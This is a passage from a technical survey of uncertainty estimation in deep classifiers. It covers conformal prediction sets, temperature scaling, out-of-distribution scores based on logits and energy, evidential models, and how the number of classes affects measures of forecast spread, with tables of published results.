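On real images, the penalty removes most of the adaptive method's extra classes. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) compared the three methods on ImageNet, using a 152-layer ResNet and a coverage target of 90 percent. All three came within 0.1 percentage points of the target. The average set had 1.95 classes with the basic method, 6.34 with the adaptive one and 2.71 with the regularized one. The basic method produced the smallest sets, but its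 coverage was less even across classes. In the 5 percent of classes furthest from the target, coverage was off by an average of 23.1 points with the basic method, 16.0 with the adaptive one and 17.6 with the regularized one.

### Temperature scaling and set size

Dabah and Tirer found that the adaptive methods gave larger sets after temperature scaling, even though scaling improved the probabilities. The table gives their average set sizes before and after scaling, again at 90 percent coverage.

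| Data and network | Temperature | Basic | Adaptive | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

An average set size below 1 means that some sets were empty. The CIFAR-10 network is right 94.6 percent of the time, so the basic method can reach 90 percent coverage while giving some inputs no class.

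A temperature above 1 lowers the running totals for every forecast, and so lowers the threshold. The sets grow because the threshold depends on hard inputs, whose forecasts are usually flat already, so it falls less than the totals of typical forecasts. Suppose forecast B sets the threshold at 0.91, its running total at the true class, which is eighth on the list. A confident forecast with 0.95 on one class and the rest shared equally by nine others then gives a set of one class. At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls to 0.84, but the confident forecast's leading class falls to 0.59, so its set needs seven classes. Dabah and Tirer prove that the threshold falls, but their explanation of why the sets grow relies on simplifying assumptions.

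With the adaptive method on CIFAR-100, the larger sets reduced the average coverage error in the worst 5 percent of classes from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points. Dabah and Tirer therefore recommend using one temperature for the probabilities shown to the user and another for building the sets, with the second chosen according to whether small sets or consistent coverage across classes matters more. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) derives an upper limit on the average size of adaptive sets, and this limit falls as the temperature falls. The paper also proposes tuning the classifier's probabilities specifically to make the sets smaller.

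More recent results on aerial photographs fit this account. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), temperature scaling usually changed coverage by less than 1 percentage point. Its effect on set size depended on whether the fitted temperature sharpened or softened the probabilities. Larger sets after an update may therefore result from a new temperature rather than harder inputs.

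### Coverage is an average

The guarantee holds on average across the population of inputs, not for each one. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90 percent of people belong to one group and 10 percent to another. If the sets always include the right answer for the first group and never for the second, coverage is still 90 percent. Romano and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for every input without strong assumptions about the data.

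A small set can therefore be less reliable than a large one. Suppose 500 inputs receive two-class sets like A's and 500 receive eight-class sets like B's. If the true class is in 420 of the small sets and 480 of the large ones, overall coverage is 90 percent, but the small sets, which look more certain, are wrong four times as often. The standard guarantee does not rule this out. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking for it by measuring coverage separately for each range of set sizes.

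The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With nine calibration examples and a 90 percent target, the formula given by Angelopoulos and Bates implies a 13 percent chance that true coverage is below 80 percent. With 1,000 examples, coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 percent. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that a guarantee valid for any number of examples may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few. It recommends a stricter guarantee that applies to the calibration set in use.

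### Rare classes

One way to address the problem of averages is to require 90 percent coverage for each class separately. The engineer calibrates a separate threshold for each class, using only examples of that class. This takes at least nine examples per class for 90 percent coverage, and at least 99 for 99 percent coverage. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the method must include that class in every set.

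In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) measured set sizes and coverage on two collections of photographs, Pl@ntNet-300K (1,081 plant species) and iNaturalist-2018 (8,142 species). In both, a few species are common and most are rare. At a 90 percent coverage target, a separate threshold for each species produced sets averaging 780 and 7,430 species respectively, too large to help someone identify a plant. The basic method produced sets averaging 1.57 species on Pl@ntNet-300K, but coverage was 50 percent or less for 421 of the species.

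Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. One divides each class's probability by how common the class is before applying the threshold. A rare species with a probability of 0.01 and a frequency of 1 in 10,000 then enters the set before a common one with a probability of 0.05 and a frequency of 1 in 100. They show that if the probabilities are exact, no other rule with the same average set size has higher coverage when all classes count equally. On Pl@ntNet, the average set grew to 2.57 species, and the number of species with coverage of 50 percent or less fell to 180. Giving extra weight to 33 at-risk species improved their coverage further and made the sets only slightly larger.

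The other compromise mixes the single threshold with the separate ones. Giving the separate thresholds 99 percent of the weight instead of 100 percent shrank the average set from 780 to 7.6 species on Pl@ntNet and from 7,430 to 55.8 on iNaturalist. The classifier gives rare species probabilities near zero, so even slightly tightening their thresholds excludes them from most sets. The guaranteed coverage falls from 90 to 80 percent, although actual coverage stayed close to 90 percent.

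Neither method guarantees any level of coverage averaged equally over classes. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) provides such a guarantee by weighting the calibration examples according to their class. Some rare classes can still have poor coverage if higher coverage of other classes offsets it.

### People choosing from sets

Most decisions require a single answer, so a person usually has to choose from the set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with three tasks: naming objects photographed from awkward angles, identifying emotions in online comments and classifying names in sentences. Participants worked without help from the model, with its three most probable classes, or with regularized conformal sets. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set on the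 calibration data.

| Task | Classes | Model's own accuracy | Coverage, top three | Coverage, conformal | Average conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 10 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three classes in all three tasks, and each difference was statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the sets' varying sizes, which indicate uncertainty. But the conformal sets were also smaller on average, so participants may instead have benefited from having fewer wrong options. No group saw only the model's top label, so the trial does not show that a set is better than a single prediction.

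*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared prediction sets with the top label alone, using 600 online participants. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2024), which ran the study, reports that each person labeled 16 images, 12 of them out-of-distribution. On easy images, people did no better with sets than with the top label alone. The sets were more useful on out-of-distribution images, especially when small. The guarantee of conformal prediction does not apply to such images, so this benefit came from the suggested labels themselves.

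The benefit can also be unequal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports further randomized trials in which sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of inputs than for others. Equalizing coverage across the groups widened the gap, because raising coverage for a group that is hard to classify requires larger sets, and people make less use of large sets. The paper recommends equalizing set sizes instead. This is evidence against treating equal coverage as sufficient, even where there are enough data to achieve it.

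Some systems require people to choose from the set. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested a related idea with 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent narrowed the available actions, and the player had to pick from the rest. Players with this help did about 30 percent better than those without it and over 2 percent better than the agent alone. However, the researchers set how far the system narrowed the choices based on results in the game, not a coverage target.

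Requiring an expert to choose from the set can also do harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that an expert who would have chosen the right class without the set must get it wrong if the set omits that class. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies one remedy, which is to show the set only when it is likely to help. Its data come from a 16-class labeling task in which 145 people worked without sets and others saw sets of every size from 1 to 16.

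### What a set leaves out

A set is unordered, so the sets for A and B do not show that the leading class is only narrowly ahead in A but far ahead of each rival in B. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues deliberately withheld the model's ranking and probabilities from participants. A practical system could show both alongside the set, but the coverage guarantee would not make the probabilities correct.

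A set may also include classes that an expert would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the sets of labels several experts had given each image. The conformal sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue more broadly that it is unclear how coverage relates to what a decision-maker needs.

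A set can omit a class that would be especially harmful to miss. B's eight-class set leaves out two of nine equally probable rivals, and one of those two could be melanoma, which is far more harmful to miss than a wart. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) addresses this problem with sets that target severe errors, and tests whether the data support a claim that such errors are rare. The data were enough to certify a severe-error limit of 5 percent in two of three medical imaging tasks. None of the three had enough severe cases to certify a 1 percent limit, even if the method had made no mistakes. Certifying a 1 percent limit at 95 percent confidence takes 299 severe cases without an error for a single claim, and more when several claims are tested at once.

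## The view that class probabilities discard too much

Measures of spread, calibration tests and the usual prediction sets all start from a classifier's probabilities. Some researchers object that softmax has already removed useful information about how strongly the input resembles anything the network has learned. They also argue that a flat probability vector can result from either an ambiguous input or an unfamiliar one, and that the vector alone doesn't show which.

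### What softmax removes

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

exp(zₖ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Suppose the network for cats, dogs and rabbits gives these logits to two photographs:

| Photograph | Logits | Probabilities | Largest logit | log Σ exp(logit) |
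|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1, 0) | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | 2 | 2.41 |
| Second | (12, 11, 10) | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | 12 | 12.41 |

The first photograph provides weak evidence for all three animals, as a picture of a teapot might, while the second provides strong evidence for all three. Every score computed from the probabilities, including entropy and the margin, is the same for both, because the probabilities do not preserve the logits' absolute size. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares ways of detecting out-of-distribution inputs to plant disease classifiers, gives this loss as the reason to compute a score from the logits instead.

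### The maximum-logit score

The simplest such score is the largest logit. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it for classifiers with many classes in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Many ImageNet classes look alike, and a network may divide the probability among them, so a familiar image can have a low top-class probability only because its exact class is hard to determine.

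For example, suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives a photograph of a dog a logit of 10 for each of five similar breeds and 0 for every other class. Suppose it gives an unknown object a logit of 7 for one class and 0 for the other 999.

| Photograph | Largest logit | Top-class probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0.20 | 1.71 |
| Unknown object | 7 | 0.52 | 3.98 |

The top-class probability wrongly ranks the dog as less familiar than the unknown object, and the largest logit ranks them correctly. But entropy also ranks them correctly, because nearly all of the dog's probability is on five classes, while almost half of the object's is spread over 999 classes. The argument is therefore stronger against the top-class probability than against class probabilities in general.

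Hendrycks and colleagues tested the score on networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar inputs | Top-class probability | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 0.901 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet | Average | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| Places365 | Average of five sets | 0.760 | 0.858 |
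| Places365 | Artificial blobs | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Places365 | Textures | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Places365 | Scenes of other kinds | 0.61 | 0.64 |

As Hendrycks and colleagues expected, the gain was negligible with ten classes and larger on the two big collections, ImageNet and Places365. But it was much larger on Places365 than on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has more classes, so the number of classes cannot fully explain the gain. Much of the Places365 gain also came from artificial blobs. Without them, the average gain falls from about 10 points to 6, and for real scenes of unknown kinds it was only 3.

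### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits:

energy = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Lower energy indicates a more familiar input. The negative energy, which is the last column of the table of two photographs, is always at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K. The top-class probability p₁ depends on the difference between the two:

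log p₁ = largest logit − negative energy

Both terms tend to be high for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what distinguishes these inputs from unfamiliar ones. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number top-class probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that, for a given largest logit, strong rival classes lower the top-class probability, raise the negative energy, and do not affect the maximum-logit score. The best way to treat a rival's logit varied with the network and the logit's rank. On a Swin Transformer, a type of image network, the maximum-logit score worked best of the three. When two inputs have the same top-class probability, as those that receive forecasts A and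 B do, the maximum-logit and energy scores always rank them in the same order of familiarity, because the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by the same amount for both.

Liu and colleagues tested energy on six collections of unfamiliar pictures, using a threshold set to accept 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures. The top-class probability wrongly accepted an average of 51.0 percent of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 33.0 percent for energy. The average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for textures and house numbers. Further training worked better than changing the score. When they trained the network to give low energy to CIFAR-10 pictures and high energy to a large collection of other pictures, it accepted only 3.3 percent of the unfamiliar test pictures. A similar softmax-based method accepted 8.5 percent.

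They also argue that energy reflects how probable an input is under the training data. Ordinary training cannot guarantee this, because cross-entropy depends only on the class probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the loss, and the constant can differ between inputs, so the energies could be arbitrary. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether energy identifies unfamiliar inputs.

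### Later benchmarks

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 40 detection methods under the same conditions. They divided the unfamiliar pictures into "near" ones, which are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and "far" ones, which are easier. The table gives some of their AUROCs. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Top-class probability | After temperature scaling | Largest logit | Energy |
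|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.765 | 0.759 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.852 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.895 |

The logit scores had a clear advantage only for far images on the full ImageNet. For near images, temperature scaling did best of the four in every case, although it uses only the probabilities. It also closed about half of the gap for far images on ImageNet. The rest of the probability vector can therefore provide much of the benefit that researchers attribute to logits.

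Even the advantage for far images may partly reflect differences in photographic style. To test this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, selected 31,807 images in 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet itself comes from. These images show unfamiliar objects in a familiar style. Yang and colleagues averaged results over 13 networks:

| Task | Top-class probability | Largest logit | Energy |
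|---|---|---|---|
| Detect new classes, images from another source | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| Detect new classes, images from the same source | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Detect new classes and wrong labels, images from the same source | 0.869 | 0.841 | 0.831 |

The advantage of the largest logit shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7 when the style was the same. Both logit scores did worse than the top-class probability when the task also included catching wrong labels on familiar images. Yang and colleagues compared the rankings to find out why, and found that the largest logit ranked images of new classes no lower than the top-class probability did, but ranked wrongly labeled ImageNet images higher. This helps in recognizing those images as familiar but makes the mistakes harder to find.

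Energy also changed a lot when a picture was altered in harmless ways. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich lowered the network's top-class probability from about 100 to 98 percent, which was still higher than for 95.3 percent of the images of new classes. The ostrich's energy made it look more familiar than over 99 percent of those images before the zoom, but than only 83.7 percent afterward.

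More recent work confirms that the best score depends on the task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple probability scores were best at identifying wrong labels for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs varied with the network and with how different the inputs were from the training data. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a trade-off in which many methods that beat the top-class probability at detecting unfamiliar inputs get worse at separating correct from wrong labels on familiar ones.

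Logit scores have practical advantages. *In or Out?* (2023) tested a vision transformer on artificial inputs such as noise and blank images. The top-class probability failed seven of the tests, while the largest logit and energy each failed two. *CORE* (2026) reports that logit scores are more consistent across network designs than the alternatives but miss any unfamiliar input that produces confident logits. Scores based on how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data can catch some of these inputs.

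### How much the missing constant matters

The example of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) assumes that a network can raise all its logits together. Measurements by Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, suggest that trained networks do little of this. A network's last layer computes each class's logit by multiplying the network's internal representation of the input by a list of weights for that class and adding a constant. In the networks they measured, these lists tended to have similar lengths and point in evenly spaced directions, and the constants were small. If these patterns held exactly and the constants were zero, the lists of weights would sum to zero, and so would the logits for every input.

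The probabilities would then determine the logits completely. Both photographs would have logits of (1, 0, −1), and softmax would remove nothing. The largest logit would be

z₁ = log p₁ − average of log pₖ over all K classes

This amounts to another measure of spread. It is 2.34 for forecast B. For forecast A, it depends on the actual values of the "zeros" and is about 5.2 if each is one in a thousand and 10.7 if each is one in a million. Like entropy, the maximum-logit score would therefore rank A as the more confident forecast, but it would be far more sensitive to the smallest probabilities.

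Real networks only approximate this arrangement, especially with many classes, because related classes such as dog breeds share features. The logits may therefore contain some information that the full probability vector lacks. But the other probabilities may contain most of what a user loses by looking only at the top-class probability. This would also explain why temperature scaling recovers so much of the advantage. Cattelan and Silva's normalized logits, tested on 84 ImageNet classifiers, are another way of using the logits.

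### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

The other complaint would apply even if the logits contained no extra information. Pearce and colleagues illustrate it with a network trained on handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and no amount of training data would settle which digit it is. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. They call the uncertainty epistemic when the network is given a picture of clothing, because its training did not cover such images.

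A network could assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two classes and zero to the other eight either because the sample is ambiguous or because it is unlike the training data. These cases call for different responses. An expert looking at the same image of an ambiguous sample could be just as unsure, so the laboratory might need a different kind of test. If the sample is only unfamiliar to the network, an expert might identify it at once, and adding similar samples to the training data would help the network.

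In practice, networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues note that scores based on softmax detect these inputs with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 in published experiments, and that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. One of the two reasons they identify is that a network's layers filter out everything except the features that distinguish its classes. Unfamiliar inputs seldom have these features in the usual combinations, so they produce weaker internal signals, which flatten the probabilities just as a temperature above 1 would.

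The other reason is the even spacing of the classes, which leaves a large region between them where confidence is low. Pearce and colleagues tested this by training small networks on three kinds of digit and showing them pictures of clothing. They either fixed the final weights in various arrangements or let the network learn them. Every network labeled about 99.5 percent of the digits correctly, but only those with evenly spaced or learned weights detected the clothing well. Detection fails mainly when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones in the network's last layer, because neither the probabilities nor the logits can then separate them.

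### Evidential models

An evidential model tries to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace softmax with a function that gives each class an amount of evidence eₖ, which can be zero but not negative. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole probability vectors:

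αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σ αₖ, mean probability of class k = αₖ / S, uncertainty = K / S

With no evidence, S equals K, the uncertainty is 1 and every class has the same mean probability. As evidence accumulates, the distribution concentrates around its mean. Two evidential models could both report forecast B as the mean while having very different amounts of evidence:

| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
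|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the leading class | 12.5 | 134 |
| Evidence for each of the other nine | 0 | 9 |
| S | 22.5 | 225 |
| Mean probabilities | 0.6, and nine at 0.0444 | 0.6, and nine at 0.0444 |
| Standard deviation of the leading probability | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Uncertainty | 0.44 | 0.04 |

A user could read the first column as an unfamiliar input and the second as a well-understood input whose class is hard to determine.

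Forecast A cannot have weak evidence in this model. Every class has a parameter of at least 1, so its mean probability is at least 1/S. If A's eight smallest probabilities are no more than 0.001 each, S must be at least 1,000 and the uncertainty at most 0.01. High uncertainty therefore always comes with a widely spread vector, but a vector can also be widely spread when uncertainty is low.

Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the benefit by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network labeled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130, and gave both wrong labels high probability. The evidential model's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

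The main difficulty is that training data do not show how much evidence there should be. Each example normally has one label, and the probability that a Dirichlet distribution gives to one label depends only on its mean, so the labels fit both columns of the table equally well. Other parts of the training objective determine the total evidence. Sensoy and colleagues add the variance of the probabilities to the squared error, which adds 0.026 and 0.003 for these two distributions. For a given mean, more evidence always lowers this term. A separate penalty discourages evidence for the wrong classes, so the reported uncertainty depends partly on the weight the engineer gives that penalty.

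Uncertainty from lack of knowledge should vanish with unlimited training data. Jürgens and colleagues showed in 2024 that evidential models' estimates of it do not necessarily do so, according to a summary in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026). The estimates also depend heavily on the training settings. Another critical paper from 2024, by Shen and colleagues, found that evidential models can still be good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

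### Softmax as an evidential model

Hayta and colleagues show that an ordinary softmax classifier fits into the same framework. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), without the added 1, the Dirichlet mean is exactly the softmax output. S is the sum of the exponentials, and its logarithm is Liu and colleagues' negative energy. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same class probabilities, but S is about 11 for the first and 245,000 for the second. An ordinary classifier therefore already produces a number that could serve as total evidence, but its training gives that number no definite meaning.

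Evidential training usually averages the loss over the whole Dirichlet distribution. Hayta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this average approaches the ordinary loss at the mean as the evidence grows, and the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/S. If the leading class in forecast B is correct, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.511, while the average is 0.526 for the column with weak evidence and 0.512 for the column with strong evidence. Once the evidence is strong, the averaged loss therefore barely constrains the total, S.

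They compared the methods on Google Speech Commands, which contains recordings of spoken words in 30 classes. For each score, they chose a threshold at which 99.9 percent of the accepted labels were correct. The table gives the percentage of all recordings that the network both accepted and labeled correctly, averaged over five runs. "Penalty" in the table refers to the penalty on evidence for wrong classes.

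| Model | Ranked by entropy | Ranked by total evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax with the penalty | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential, cross-entropy | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential, without the penalty | 75.6 | 47.1 |

Total evidence was useful mainly when training included the penalty, and even then it did no better than entropy. Ordinary softmax with entropy had the highest average, although results varied considerably between runs. This counts against evidential models as a way of finding mistakes on familiar inputs. The recordings included no unfamiliar words, so the experiment did not test total evidence on the task where it should be most useful.

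### Human labels as a test of ambiguity

One way to check what a flat forecast means is to see whether people disagree about the same input. If many people label an ambiguous digit, some will choose 1 and others 7. But nearly all of them will recognize a photograph of a teapot, even if a network trained only on animals gives a flat forecast for it. A flat forecast on an input that people find easy therefore points to a gap in what the network has learned.

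Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions*, define ambiguity independently of any network. A collision occurs when the same input appears twice with different classes, such as two patients with identical symptoms, one with multiple sclerosis and the other with a vitamin B12 deficiency. If a forecast gives the true class frequencies for an input, the chance that two observations of that input have different classes is the forecast's Gini index, which is 0.48 for A and 0.62 for B.

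Friedbaum and colleagues organize the collision rates into a table with an entry for every pair of classes, which shows which classes are hard to tell apart. Collisions are nearly impossible to count directly because two patients almost never have exactly the same measurements. The researchers therefore train a second model to predict whether two inputs belong to the same class, and estimate the rates from its predictions.

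Asking many people to label each item avoids this problem, although their disagreement can also reflect carelessness or different understandings of the classes. CIFAR-10H, for example, has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Suppose 30 of 50 people choose one class for an image and 20 choose another. Forecast A matches these shares exactly. Forecast B gives the top class the right probability but the second class only 0.0444, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human labels is 0.88.

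Estimating how people divide among the classes takes many labels per item. If the true share for a class is 60 percent, an estimate from 50 labels has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With five labels the error is about 22 points, too large to tell a clear case from a borderline one. Large groups of qualified raters are expensive, so some researchers simulate them.

Spilz, Oppel and Munz (2026), in *Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation*, did this for physiotherapy exercises recorded with motion sensors. Their four datasets each had about 600 to 760 repetitions and three or four classes. In two of them, three to five people had scored each repetition and often disagreed. Physiotherapists' rules assign a class by checking whether quantities such as joint angles pass thresholds. Spilz and colleagues created 100 artificial raters that apply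 the same rules with slightly different thresholds. For angles, the thresholds have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If a single rule decides the class and a joint angle is 1.3 degrees past the average threshold, about 60 raters assign one class and 40 the other, much like forecast A.

They trained one network to reproduce the raters' shares and another to predict only the most common class. The network trained on the shares was at least as accurate as the other on all four datasets. It also more reliably identified ambiguous repetitions and the classes they fell between. This supports the complaint that training with a single label per example hides ambiguity.

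The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, though. A repetition with a 60–40 split always received the majority class as its single label, so even a perfect network would learn to give that class a probability of 1. If one randomly chosen person labeled each item instead, about 40 percent of such repetitions would receive the other label, and a network could learn the 60–40 split from many similar examples. The artificial raters also disagree only about thresholds, whereas real ones may overlook a movement or interpret a rule differently. The experiment shows that a network's forecasts can reflect ambiguity when its training labels do, but the spread of an ordinary classifier's forecasts may still not match real human disagreement.

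## How the number and likeness of classes change the picture

The spread of a forecast depends partly on the list of classes. A longer list allows the probability outside the top class to spread more widely, and a list with several names for the same thing can make a forecast look uncertain when it is not. Both effects apply to language models, because their vocabularies are huge and most answers can be worded in several ways.

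### Entropy at a fixed top-class probability

As the earlier comparison of A and B showed, entropy at a top-class probability of p is h(p), the uncertainty about whether the top label is right, plus 1 − p times the entropy among the other K − 1 classes. The entropy among the other classes is zero if one rival has the whole remainder, and it reaches its maximum, log(K − 1), if all the rivals are equal. For p of at least 0.5, therefore,

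h(p) ≤ entropy ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) log(K − 1)

Forecast A's entropy is at the lower limit and forecast B's is at the upper one. With two classes, log(K − 1) is zero, so the limits coincide and the top-class probability determines the entropy. At a top-class probability of 0.6, the gap between the limits is 0.28 with three classes, 0.88 with ten and 2.76 with 1,000. At 0.99, the gap is only 0.07 even with 1,000 classes, so the number of classes matters mainly for less confident forecasts like A and B.

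The upper limit also applies when p is below 0.5, but the lower limit is then too low, because a single rival with the whole remainder would be more probable than the leader. *Beyond Top-1*, which examines the full forecasts of image classifiers, shows that the effective number of classes is at least 1/p for every p. This holds because entropy is the average of log(1/pₖ), which is smallest for the leader. A top-class probability of 0.25 therefore means at least four effective classes. At 0.6 the bound is 1.67, below the true minimum of 1.96, which A has.

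### Comparing spread across tasks

The table extends forecast B to more classes. The leader keeps 0.6, and all the other classes share 0.4 equally.

| Classes | Each rival | Entropy | Effective number | 1 / Σ p² | Normalized entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0444 | 1.55 | 4.7 | 2.65 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 2.51 | 12.3 | 2.77 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 3.44 | 31 | 2.78 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

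The fifth column, the inverse sum of squares, is another way to count classes. It is the exponential of the collision entropy, −log Σ p², which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include among their scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The leader alone adds 0.36 to the sum of squares, so this count stays below 1/0.36, or about 2.8, however many classes there are. The effective number has no upper limit. For forecasts of this form it equals 1.96 × (K − 1)^0.4, so it grows by a factor of about 2.5 when the number of classes grows tenfold.

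Normalized entropy, by contrast, falls from 0.67 to 0.50, and it would approach 0.4, the size of the remainder, as the number of classes kept growing. A user who declines forecasts with more than five effective classes would accept B with ten classes and decline it with 100. A user who declines forecasts with normalized entropy above 0.6 would do the reverse.

Adding classes that receive no probability is another useful check because it leaves the forecast unchanged. The normalized entropy of A would be 0.97 with only its two classes. It is 0.29 with eight empty classes added and 0.10 with 998. The other measures in the table do not change.

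The margin, the Gini index and the inverse sum of squares are the easiest to compare across tasks, because they barely change with how finely a list divides the unlikely classes. The effective number has the same meaning in every task, but no single threshold works for all tasks. The sizes of adaptive prediction sets are even more sensitive to the number of classes. Normalized entropy is a poor choice for comparing tasks, although entropy is usually normalized for that purpose. Even with the steadier measures, two tasks with equal values can have different error rates.

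### Spread in trained networks

These limits show which forecasts are possible but not which ones networks produce. Hasegawa and Sakai (2025) simulated forecasts in *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* by drawing random logits for 2 to 1,024 classes. The largest probability fell steadily toward zero as the number of classes grew.

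They attribute the fall in top-class confidence to the average probability per class being 1/K, but it happens because the simulated logits stay on the same scale as classes are added. The average is 1/K for every probability vector, even one that gives everything to a single class, so it cannot explain the fall. If the logits follow a standard normal distribution, for example, the largest of ten averages 1.54 and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.24. The exponential of the largest logit therefore grows about 5.5 times while the total over all classes grows about 100 times, so the top class's share falls.

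Training can offset the effect of adding classes by widening the gap between the top logit and the others. To keep a probability of 0.6 when all the other logits are equal, the top logit must be ahead by 2.60 with ten classes, 5.00 with 100 and 7.31 with 1,000. Cross-entropy loss falls as the correct class's lead grows, so a trained network need not become less confident as the number of classes increases.

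In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured the remainder in three networks while studying how to stop competitors from copying a classifier. The table gives medians over the test images. The lead is the difference between the two largest logits.

| Data and network | Classes | Top-class probability | Remainder | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 10 | over 0.99999 | 0.0000008 | 14.4 |
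| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 5.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 200 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 8.3 |

The network with 200 classes left a remainder one-fifteenth the size of the one with 100. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that overconfidence depends on model quality, not the number of classes. Three networks are too few to establish that, especially as they differ in design, training and data. The 200-class network also had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet, which contains all the Tiny-ImageNet classes, while the other two were trained from scratch. Still, the results show that more classes don't always mean more spread.

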